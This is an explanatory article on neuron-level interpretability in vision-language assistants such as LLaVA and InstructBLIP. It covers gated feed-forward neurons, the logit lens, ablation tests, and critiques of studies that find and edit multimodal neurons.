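# Modality-Specific and Domain-Specific Neurons in Vision-Language Assistants

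## How a vision-language assistant handles an image, and what counts as a neuron

A vision-language assistant is a chat model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph and ask how many people it shows. Most of these assistants join two ready-made networks, an image encoder and a language model, with a small connecting part. Well-known examples such as LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL have public weights, so anyone can record their internal numbers while they answer. Several research groups have searched those numbers for single units, or neurons, that respond mainly to images, mainly to text, to both, or to one kind of image, such as medical scans. They hope to learn how the model gets from pixels to words, and perhaps to correct wrong descriptions by editing a few neurons instead of retraining the model.

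The basic method predates the chat models that use it. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) showed in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* that a language model trained only on text could caption images without any change to its weights. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained an image encoder to output two vectors of the same length as these, placed them before the text, and had a model with 7 billion parameters generate the text that followed. This can work because the later layers process a vector the same way whether it came from the lookup table or from somewhere else.

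### One photograph, step by step

As an example, we'll use the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, given a photograph of a white plate on a table and the question "What is on the table?" Liu, Li and colleagues built this model from CLIP's image encoder, a two-layer projector and the language model Vicuna in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

The encoder takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Its layers turn each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They also pass information between patches, so the vector for a piece of the plate's rim contains some information about the rest of the scene. The projector then maps each vector to the length of a word vector, which is 5,120 numbers in the 13-billion-parameter version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The resulting 576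 image tokens enter the language model in one sequence with the question's word tokens.

Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), and its 7B version has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Each layer has an attention part, which lets each position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, converts the resulting scores into probabilities, and picks a token. It appends that token to the input and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

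Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so a question cannot affect how the model processes an image that comes before it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the internal vectors of LLaVA's image tokens therefore depend on the image alone. A neuron's activation over the plate is then the same whatever the user asks. This does not hold when the question comes first, as it does in a random share of the original LLaVA's training examples.

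*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original model, which used a single matrix as its projector, and trained it in two stages. The first stage trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and the second trained the projector and language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. The image encoder stayed fixed throughout. Both stages trained the model only to predict the next token of the answer. No term in the training objective rewards an image token for resembling a particular word, so if the language model's neurons respond similarly to a picture of a plate and the word "plate", that similarity has to be discovered and explained.

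### How InstructBLIP differs

InstructBLIP passes a much smaller representation of the image to its language model. It connects the two with the Q-Former (Querying Transformer), taken from the earlier model *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), where it has 32 learned query vectors of 768 numbers each. The queries draw information from the image encoder's output through attention, and a linear layer then maps the 32 results to the language model's input size. Li and colleagues compare the Q-Former's output with the 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each that one of their image encoders produces, and describe the Q-Former as a bottleneck that forces the queries to keep the information most relevant to the text.

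*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) added the user's question to the Q-Former's input, so the 32 image tokens already depend on what the user wants to know. Removing this feature from one version of the model lowered accuracy on a set of science questions with images from 70.4 to 63.4 per cent.

The two designs affect how neurons can be studied. Each LLaVA image token belongs to a place in the picture, so researchers can map where a neuron is active. An InstructBLIP image token can combine information from anywhere in the picture and changes with the question. Dai and colleagues also kept the language model frozen, so its neurons have exactly the weights that text training gave them. If one of these neurons responds to pictures of plates, it did not learn to do so from pictures, whereas a neuron in LLaVA might have.

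### The neuron and its formula

Most neuron studies look at the feed-forward blocks of the language model. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, justify this choice by size and by earlier findings: the blocks hold two thirds of the language model's parameters, and previous work had tied them to the handling of both text and images. In its plain form a block computes

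$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \mathrm{act}(xW_1)\,W_2 = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{act}(x \cdot w_j).$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the block at one position. Neuron $j$ is one coordinate of the hidden layer, with a column of input weights $w_j$, an activation $a_j$ and a row of output weights $v_j$. The function act passes positive numbers through and maps negative ones to zero or close to it. So the neuron measures how far $x$ points in the direction of $w_j$ and adds $v_j$, scaled by $a_j$, to the block's output.

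LLaMA-based models do something slightly different. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed blocks in which the activation of one projection multiplies a second projection of the same input. In the SwiGLU variant, which LLaMA uses, the number that scales the output row is

$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot w_j), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

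where $g_j$ holds the gate weights. The block now needs three weight matrices instead of two, and Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the cost level. His tests favoured the gated forms, but he offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

Most papers on vision-language neurons still print the plain formula. These include Pan and colleagues' paper and *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024), although both assistants studied in *MMNeuron* run on Vicuna, which has gated blocks. *MMNeuron* counts a neuron as "active" whenever its activation exceeds zero, but in a gated block it is unclear whether "activation" means the gate's value or the whole product. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), whose method for text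 models *MMNeuron* adapts, prints both formulas and applies the test to the gate's value alone, before the multiplication.

| Gate input $x \cdot g_j$ | Second projection $x \cdot w_j$ | Gate value after Swish | Multiplier of the output row | "Active"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | yes |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | yes |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.86 | 0.03 | yes |
| −1 | −4 | −0.27 | 1.1 | no |

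An "active" neuron may add its output vector, subtract it, or contribute almost nothing, and an "inactive" one may still contribute moderately. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative and that the small negative values of Swish sometimes matter.

Testing whether the product is positive would be a poor fix, because its sign is an arbitrary result of training. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_j$ and $v_j$ reverses the sign of the product without changing what the neuron does. The gate rule at least has a stable meaning, namely that the gate is open. Another option is to raise the threshold. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) replaced zero with a percentile of all activations,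 so that barely open gates no longer count.

The choice between the gate value and the product also matters for interventions. Setting either to zero removes the neuron's contribution. But if the gate is fixed at a high value, the sign of the second projection still determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) count 352,256 neurons in LLaVA-1.5 7B, in 32 blocks of 11,008. Huo and colleagues also count neurons in parts outside the language model, and report 454,700 for LLaVA-NeXT, a later version with a Vicuna of the same size, and 665,600 for InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-NeXT, adding 24 encoder blocks of 4,096 neurons and 4,096 in the projector to the 352,256 gives 454,656. "One per cent of the neurons" can therefore mean quite different sets in different papers.

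### The residual stream and the logit lens

Attention and the feed-forward block each add their output to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can examine what any single part contributed.

The last step of the model multiplies the final state of the stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per token of the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that last step early, to the state at some intermediate layer, as if all later layers added nothing. Suppose a toy model has a stream of just two numbers and three words, with output vectors (2, 1) for "plate", (0, 2) for "the" and (−1, 1) for "dog". Halfway through the model, the state over a patch of the plate is (1.5, 0.5). The scores are 3.5, 1 and −1. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*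 (2026) writes out the usual conversion to probabilities, in which one exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and here it gives about 91, 8 and 1 per cent. The lens reads "plate". (Real models also rescale the state first.)

The same arithmetic works for one neuron. If its output row is (0.5, −0.5) and its activation is 2, it adds (1, −1) to the stream, which raises the score of "plate" by 1 and lowers the other two words by 2 each. Pan and colleagues multiply the activation by the match between the output weights and a word's output vector, and call the result the neuron's contribution score for that word. In a gated block, the activation has to be the full product, or the contribution score can have the wrong sign. The contribution score also covers only the neuron's direct effect, so a neuron in layer 5 that acts by activating neurons in layer 20 may score near zero.

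The lens works some of the time on real image tokens. *Encoded but Unused* applied it to patches of a plate in LLaVA and got nothing useful in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaVA-1.5, 23.7 per cent of the patches on an object gave the right word for that object in the best layer for each image. The same analysis found 6.5 per cent for the small Qwen2-VL-2B. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the readings in late layers can also be commas, articles and prepositions.

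When the logit lens finds no interpretable word for an image token, that is weak evidence that the information is missing. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with the internal vectors of words in whole sentences, instead of with the output vectors that the logit lens uses. Across 15 models, they could interpret 68 per cent of image tokens with their method and 24 per cent with the logit lens. Their standard is generous, since a token passes if a GPT-5 judge accepts any one of five candidate words, including words for something elsewhere in the picture. But they applied it to both methods, so the gap is hard to dismiss.

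### Why one neuron can answer to unrelated things

Many neurons stand for more than one thing, and researchers call them polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which Gerstner and Schütze trace to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In superposition, a network stores features as directions in its vector space that are not at right angles to one another, so a feature corresponds to a combination of a few neurons.

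Suppose "plate" activates neurons 1 and 2, "parking ticket" activates 1 and 3, and "violin" activates 2 and 3. The three neurons then represent three concepts, though none is specific to one concept. Because 11,008 neurons form about 60 million pairs, this scheme could represent far more concepts than there are neurons. However, concepts can be confused when they occur together. A plate and a parking ticket together activate all three neurons, including the pair for "violin". The scheme works as long as most concepts are absent most of the time.

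The examples that activate neuron 1 most strongly will include both plates and parking tickets, or only plates if those activate it more. Switching the neuron off damages both concepts. Gating complicates this further, because one neuron can be strongly positive in one kind of context and strongly negative in another. Single neurons can still be useful. Gerstner and Schütze also cite a middle position from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who hold that features are combinations of a few neurons and sometimes just one.

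### Four tests for a claim about a neuron

Suppose someone reports that neuron 188 in layer 20 is a plate neuron. The easiest check is to record its activation on many inputs and see whether it responds selectively, with high activation for plates and low activation for everything else in the comparison set the researchers chose. Tang and colleagues look for neurons that are active often in one or two languages and seldom in the others, and *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* objects that the result depends on which languages are in the set. Similarly, whether a neuron counts as selective for medical scans among five kinds of image depends on what the other four are.

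In ablation, the experimenter sets a neuron's activation to zero and measures what gets worse. The standard comparison is a random control, in which the experimenter switches off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Tang and colleagues ran both the ablation and this control in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They switched off the neurons specific to one language, about 5,000 to 6,000 for each language, and had GPT-4 mark the model's answers from 1 to 10.

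| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Unlike the chosen neurons, the random ones hardly matter, but this control is fairly easy to beat. A chosen neuron had to be active on more than half of all tokens in at least one language, which makes it one of the most active in the model, and a random neuron is usually much less active. A fairer control would match the chosen neurons for layer and activity. Comparing the chosen sets with each other is more informative. Disabling the Chinese set hurts Chinese far more than it hurts French or Spanish, so those neurons do have something to do with Chinese. The French and Spanish sets are nearly interchangeable, so "French neurons" seems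 too narrow a name for the French set.

The experimenter can also activate a neuron artificially and check whether the expected output appears. LLaMA-2 tends to answer Chinese questions in English, and Tang and colleagues changed the language of its output by activating some language-specific neurons and deactivating others. For a plate neuron, the equivalent result would be a caption that mentions a plate when the photograph has none.

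All three results should hold when the inputs change, because with hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will fit any small set of photographs by chance. Tang and colleagues took a reasonable precaution by selecting their neurons on Wikipedia text and then testing them on translated chat questions. Selecting and testing on the same images does not guard against chance fits.

A neuron that passes one of these tests may fail the others, and most trouble comes from confusing "changing it changes the output" with "the model relies on it". If a neuron never exceeds 3 on ordinary photographs and an experimenter sets it to 50, the caption may well change, but this does not show that the model uses the neuron when it describes a plate without intervention. Evidence of reliance has to come from ordinary inputs. Removing the neuron's normal activity should reduce the ability in question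 by more than a matched control does, and by more than it reduces unrelated abilities. This test can still miss reliance, because other neurons may carry the same information and hide the loss. It can also overstate reliance, because zero can be an abnormal value for a neuron that is usually active, in which case part of the damage comes from the abnormal value itself.

If switching off "visual" neurons lowers a model's accuracy on questions about pictures, the cause may be damage to its language ability, because a model can answer some of these questions without seeing the picture. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues' model answered 29.5 per cent of one set of questions correctly, and a version they trained with every picture blacked out still got 26.2 per cent, using the wording of the questions and general knowledge. A test on text alone is needed to distinguish damage to language from damage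 to visual processing.

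## Neurons in a text-only language model that turn image features into words

The best-known neurons that respond to both pictures and words are in the image encoder of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues describe a CLIP neuron that responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". They also classified 50 neurons from a late layer by hand, and judged 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic, with recognisable parts. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to piggy banks and also to a row of dollar signs. Forcing this neuron to activate can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI found no neuron for San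 Francisco, although CLIP often recognises photographs taken there.

These findings don't show what happens inside a language model, because Goh and colleagues studied only CLIP's vision side. The words in their experiments were pictures of letters, while a language model receives words as tokens. CLIP was also trained on captions, which favored grouping images by the concepts people write about. If an assistant with a CLIP encoder has a spider neuron in its language model, the encoder may already have done most of the processing that turns pixels into the concept.

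### A language model that never learned from images

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, got around this problem by studying a model whose image encoder had been trained without text. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, had built this model by connecting two pretrained networks with a single linear layer. The image encoder, BEIT, learned by predicting hidden parts of images, without labels or captions. It turns an image into 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The language model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and learned only from text. The linear layer maps each image vector to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J takes as input. Merullo and colleagues trained only this layer, which has about 4.2 million weights, on about 3 million captioned images.

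A linear layer can rotate, stretch or drop directions in the image vectors, but it can't compute a rule such as "fur and a mane together mean a horse". Any such step has to happen in BEIT or GPT-J. GPT-J's neurons, like those in InstructBLIP's frozen language model, have only the weights learned from text.

Schwettmann and colleagues compare the setup to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. The comparison is a bit loose because the linear layer learned from images paired with captions. Its training signal also passed back through GPT-J, so training could steer the image vectors towards whatever GPT-J's neurons already responded to.

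The resulting captions are poor. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions, Merullo and colleagues measured a score of 22.3 with BEIT, 54.9 with CLIP and 5.2 with an untrained BEIT, using a metric that rewards informative words shared with the human captions. The model named the right animal in 13 per cent of animal pictures with BEIT and 59 per cent with CLIP, though its wrong guesses with BEIT were usually similar animals. Schwettmann and colleagues describe the BEIT captions as on par with CLIP's, which is hard to reconcile with these results. BEIT seems to convey broad visual properties, such as whether an animal lives in water, better than exact categories. When Merullo and colleagues used a BEIT that had also been trained on labelled images, the caption score rose to 51.0.

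### Scoring a neuron by its gradient

To find the neurons behind a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues took its first noun, $c$, and gave each neuron $k$ at each image patch $p$ an attribution score:

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z^k_p}.$$

Here $Z^k_p$ is the neuron's value just before the activation function, and $y_c$ is the model's score for the noun before it converts scores into probabilities. GPT-J has plain feed-forward blocks, so the ambiguity about gated neurons does not arise. The derivative measures how fast the noun's score rises as the neuron's value rises. Multiplying it by the value estimates how much the noun's score would drop if the value were zero. For example, a neuron with a value of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 gets an attribution score of 0.6.

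The estimate assumes that the noun's score changes linearly with the neuron's value. If the score instead grew with the square of the value, a value of 2 would contribute 4, but the slope there is also 4, so multiplying the value by the slope would give 8. Schwettmann and colleagues call the method a rough heuristic. Its main advantage is that it takes little computation, since one backward pass through the network yields the scores of all 458,752 neurons at every patch.

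A neuron that is active at an image patch can't directly change the next word, because the model predicts that word at a later position. The neuron's output can reach that position only through attention. The gradient includes these indirect effects, whereas Pan and colleagues' contribution score counts only a neuron's direct effect.

Schwettmann and colleagues then applied the logit lens to each high-scoring neuron's output weights. They called a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English words of three or more letters, and about half of the neurons met this criterion. One example they give is unit 9058 in layer 12. Its top tokens include "swimming", "fishes" and "water", and it is most active on parts of images that contain water.

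Other examples are more mixed. For one photograph, the 20 highest-scoring neurons include some whose tokens concern kittens, birds, aircraft, boats and mosquitoes. Unit 15864 in layer 9, whose top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements", is in the top 20 for five of the seven photographs in Schwettmann and colleagues' supplement, so it presumably does something general that has little to do with any particular object.

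Most of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per image are in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. To check whether these neurons respond to the object itself, Schwettmann and colleagues mapped where each one was most active and compared that area with outlines of the object drawn by people. They measured the overlap by intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In all 12 object categories they tested, the chosen neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. But across eight example images, the averaged map of the top neurons scores anywhere from 0.13 to 0.68, and four of the eight are at 0.26 or below.

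They also tested selectivity on new images. For each of ten classes, they picked the 20 interpretable neurons that most often scored highly on training images, then measured their activations on validation images. The neurons were most active on their own class. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just find neurons that are active for every picture, at least once the uninterpretable ones are removed.

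### What happens to the captions

For the ablation, Schwettmann and colleagues switched off up to 6,400 neurons per image, or 1.4 per cent of the total, starting with the highest attribution scores. At 6,400, the probability of the original noun had fallen by 80 per cent on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it largely unchanged. The captions in their supplement change as follows:

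| Original caption | Top 100 off | Top 800 off | Top 6,400 off | Random 6,400 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a lion and a zebra | a tiger and a tiger | a tiger | a dog with a cat |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak | a girl in the water | a man surfing on a wave |
| the facade of the cathedral | the facade of the church | the exterior of the church | the exterior | the facade |
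| a cake with a message written on it | (unchanged) | a cake | the day | (unchanged) |
| a man and his horse | the soldiers on the road | the soldiers | the soldiers | a man and his horse |

The neurons clearly affect the captions, but they are less specific than the phrase "horse neuron" suggests. The first noun in the surfing picture's caption is "man", so the ablation targets the neurons with the highest scores for "man". The caption still mentions a man after 800 of them are ablated, but surfing changes to kayaking after 100 or fewer. Many changes also stay within the same broad category, such as from a dog to a lion or from a cathedral to a church.

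The 80 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks. The attribution score estimates how much removing a neuron would weaken the model's prediction of a noun, and the ablation measures that effect for the same noun on the same image. The result mainly confirms that the estimate works. The random neurons came from the same layers but were not matched to the chosen ones for activity, which made them a weak baseline.

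Schwettmann and colleagues call these neurons multimodal because the neurons respond to image features and promote related words. They did not test whether the same neurons respond when the word "horse" is in the input, or whether GPT-J needs them to write about horses without a picture. So the experiment links image input to word output, which is a weaker finding than showing that a neuron responds to both image tokens and word tokens.

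Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, later tried the gradient score on MiniGPT-4, an assistant built on LLaMA-2 7B. The selected neurons were again mostly in earlier layers. Sato and Takagi added strong random noise to the neurons' activations at the image tokens instead of setting them to zero. This was effective at removing the target object from captions but also affected other objects, and for a picture of a bear the model produced a long row of the letter R. Noise this strong could break a model by itself, but the same noise did less damage to other objects when added to an equal number of neurons chosen by Sato and Takagi's own method, so the gradient score probably accounts for some of the damage.

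### Whether the translation happens inside the language model

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from image to language happens inside GPT-J. Their other main evidence comes from testing the linear layer's output, which GPT-J takes as input. For 1,000 COCO images, they replaced each projected vector with the five tokens whose input vectors were nearest, and used CLIP to score how well these tokens fitted the picture. The average score was 19.17, which was not statistically significantly different from the 19.22 for random vectors. Nouns from the human captions averaged 27.89. For one patch of a snowboarder picture, the nearest tokens were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged".

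This shows only that the projected vectors do not resemble the input vectors of suitable words. They may still have meaning for the language model, and Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens, which compares image tokens with the internal vectors of words in sentences, gives good reason to think they do. Krojer and colleagues also kept the encoder and language model frozen and trained only the projector, in nine combinations of three encoders and three language models. In almost all of them, 60 to 85 per cent of image tokens were interpretable at every layer, including the input. Replacing the three-layer projector with a linear one made no substantial difference. Image tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, were also interpretable.

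Even the nearest-token method worked better in some of these models. With the language model OLMo, it found suitable words for 34 to 62 per cent of image tokens from the input onward, compared with less than 20 per cent with Qwen2. Schwettmann and colleagues' negative result may therefore be partly specific to GPT-J and BEIT and partly due to the comparison they chose.

Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input are most similar to the vectors that words have at middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. A projector can apparently produce something close to what the language model has computed for a word after reading part of a sentence, so it doesn't have to imitate the first stage of text processing. If so, "translation inside the language model" is too simple a description, because the projector already delivers some of the content in a form that the later layers can use. But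 Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the models use what LatentLens finds, and they did not examine GPT-J with BEIT.

Other work on frozen language models finds a more gradual process. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that image and text tokens have very different internal vectors, but that the paper's measure of their similarity rises during projector training and across the layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features. With a linear projector, image vectors fit the language model's text features only in the middle-to-later layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that this delay does not occur in every language model.

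These results conflict less than they seem, because a vector can carry readable content and still point in a different direction from text vectors. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports this combination in frozen text models with up to 743 billion parameters. A gradient-based method can read content in the projected image vectors from the first layers onward, although these vectors start nearly at right angles to the text tokens and merge with them only gradually. With about 50 million trained parameters, the largest model correctly answered 71.4 per cent of MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, so frozen text models can evidently do much more with images than GPT-J's captions suggest.

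The frozen design shows that a language model can have neurons that respond to visual features and help produce the right words without being trained on images. It does not show how much of the conversion from image features to words the encoder and projector have already done.

### Language models that also train on images

The GPT-J findings apply most directly to InstructBLIP, though its Q-Former does much more than a linear layer. In LLaVA, training on images may have changed the neurons' roles or given them new ones.

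The available evidence suggests that these assistants reuse what the language model already learned from text. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) studied several assistants with fine-tuned language models and found that image features bypass the early layers and enter the middle, more semantic ones. Fine-tuning strengthened the match between image features and existing text features. Training only the middle layers preserved the performance of full fine-tuning on benchmarks that depend on vision, which is stronger evidence than similarity alone.

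*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the sparse-autoencoder features most active in LLaVA-1.5 for images and for text about the same object class, and found some overlap for most classes. The comparison is exploratory, and these features are not neurons of the model itself. It seems unlikely that images turn into words at a single layer, because the depth at which content becomes readable varies by object. In *Encoded but Unused*, "plate" was readable with the logit lens only from the middle layers onward, but "hat" and "bowl" ranked at the top in the earliest layers.

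Audio models allow a rough comparison between frozen and trained language models. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond both to a sound, such as an angry voice, and to a text description of it. They shifted these neurons' activations by amounts measured on text alone, then checked whether the model reported the new label for the audio. This worked better than shifting random neurons for 18 and 17 of 24 labels in two models whose language models had been trained on audio, but for only 7 of 24 in a model whose language model was frozen. Training may therefore make neurons more widely shared between input types. However, the frozen model was built on a different language model and received a written transcript of any speech, which could still have revealed the original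 label.

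## Editing neurons to change the object named in a caption

Schwettmann and colleagues looked for neurons at the image patches, many steps before the word those neurons help to produce. Pan and colleagues, who published the final version of their paper in 2024, looked instead at the position where the model picks its next word. Their method needs no gradients, so it takes little compute. They also tried editing about five of the neurons so that a model writes "monkey" where it would have written "cat".

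### From the sum of layer outputs to a score for each neuron

Because the residual stream is a sum, the score of word $t$ at the last position splits into terms for the starting vector $h_0$, each attention output $A_l$ and each neuron:

$$u_t\cdot h = u_t\cdot h_0+\sum_l u_t\cdot A_l+\sum_l\sum_j a_{l,j}\,(v_{l,j}\cdot u_t).$$

Here $h$ is the final state, $u_t$ is the word's output vector and $l$ is the layer index. Each term of the last sum is one neuron's contribution score. For each noun in a caption, Pan and colleagues rank all the language model's neurons by contribution score and call the top ones multimodal neurons.

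The study leaves out three things. It excludes two of them, the starting vector and the attention terms, because it covers only feed-forward blocks. Omitting the attention terms is a real loss, since image information reaches the last position only through attention.

They also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the state before the model compares it with the output vectors. This omission can change the ranking of neurons for a given word, because normalisation in LLaMA-type models multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. It also divides the whole state by one number, but that step alone would not change the ranking.

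Finally, the score omits any effect a neuron has through later layers. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou distinguish "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. They point out that most methods without gradients or interventions find only value neurons. This probably explains why the neurons Pan and colleagues found are mostly in the higher layers, while the gradient method mostly found neurons in GPT-J's earlier layers.

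As an example, take a toy model with a stream of two numbers and two words, "church" with output vector (2, 1) and "snow" with (−1, 2). Three neurons are active at the last position:

| Neuron | Activation | Output row | Score for "church" | Score for "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0.5, 0.2) | 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 | 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| C | 6 | (0.1, 0.3) | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

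Neuron A ranks first. B's output row matches "church" better, but B is hardly active. C ranks second even though it raises the logits of both words equally, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) avoids this problem by using a score from Yu and Ananiadou. The score measures how much the word's log-probability changes when the component's output is added to the residual stream, so C would get zero.

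### Which results follow from the score itself

Pan and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from SBU Captions, a collection of more than a million Flickr images with captions. They studied a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and mPLUG-Owl2, an assistant built on LLaMA-2 7B. They asked each model to describe the image "in few words". For comparison, they selected neurons with the gradient method and by highest activation at the last position.

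Like Schwettmann and colleagues, they applied the logit lens to each neuron's output row. They then measured how similar the top ten words are to the noun in the caption, using BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a separate language model gives to two texts. The averages for the top ten neurons per noun were:

| Model | Contribution score | Gradient method | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
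| LLaVA | 0.794 | 0.652 | 0.236 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.726 | 0.339 | 0.626 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.730 | 0.620 | 0.360 |

This comparison is nearly circular. A neuron gets a high contribution score for "church" partly because its output row matches the output vector of "church", and the list of top words ranks words by that same match. We should therefore expect "church" and related words to appear in the list. The gradient method has no such advantage, because the output rows of neurons that act indirectly need not match any word.

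BERTScore also seems to be a poor way to evaluate these word lists. In InstructBLIP, the neurons with the highest activation scored 0.626, although their top words for a photograph of a church include smileys, "anyway" and "Accessor". In LLaVA, the three methods are much closer on MoverScore, another similarity measure, at 0.730, 0.678 and 0.664.

The test of specificity is circular outright. Pan and colleagues took the top neuron for each image and compared its average contribution score for related words with its average for random words. In LLaVA, the results were 3.549 and 0.018. But they defined the related words as the ones the neuron promotes most. Any neuron with a positive activation scores higher on its own top words than on random words, whether or not it has anything to do with the picture. (The averages over 50 words are also exactly a fifth of the averages over ten in all three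 models, to within rounding, as if the sum had stopped after ten words.)

Overlap between images is more informative. For a given noun, Pan and colleagues took five images that contain it, found the top 100 neurons for each, and counted those common to all five. The overlap was above 20 per cent in LLaVA and mostly above 40 per cent in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the gradient method, it was mainly below 10 per cent in LLaVA, below 30 in InstructBLIP and below 20 in mPLUG-Owl2. Part of the advantage again comes from the scoring method itself, because the match between a neuron's output row and the word "church" is the same for every picture. But the neuron's activation must also be high for each picture, so the result shows that the model uses many of the same neurons whenever it writes a given word.

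They also shuffled the image tokens and found that most of the top neurons stayed the same. But the captions in their examples hardly change, and they compared only nouns that appear in both captions, which again largely guarantees the same neurons.

The best evidence that these neurons respond to images comes from heatmaps. Pan and colleagues selected neurons at the last position, then mapped the same neurons' activations at the image tokens, which played no part in the selection. In their examples, the neurons for "man" or "hat" are most active over the man or the hat. They made these maps only for LLaVA, because InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens do not form a grid. Unlike Schwettmann and colleagues, they did not measure overlap with the objects' outlines, so their statement that the neurons "reliably" highlight the right area is based on a few pictures.

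None of these tests uses text-only input. A neuron that promotes "church" at the last position may do so whenever the model is about to write "church", including in an essay with no picture.

### Neurons for a word or for a thing

The lists of top words in the appendix suggest that many of the selected neurons relate more to a word than to an object. When a noun consists of several tokens, Pan and colleagues use the first token to represent the whole noun. For a photograph of a pitcher plant, InstructBLIP's top neuron for "pitcher" has the top words "pitch", "ML", "itch" and "baseball". LLaVA's top neurons for "flytrap" promote word pieces that begin with F, and its top neuron for "toy" promotes "to", "To" and "TO".

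Three of LLaVA's top four neurons for "fists" in another photograph, which shows cheering men, are also among its top four for "fence" in a picture of a flowering tree. Presumably both words start with the same token, "f".

Other neurons look like good candidates for representing a concept. One in LLaVA promotes "church" and the German "Kirche", and another promotes "religious" and "Catholic". Some of LLaVA's neurons for "grass" promote words such as "woods", "leaf" and "garden". A top-five list can mix both kinds of neuron, and the contribution score does not separate them because both promote the right word.

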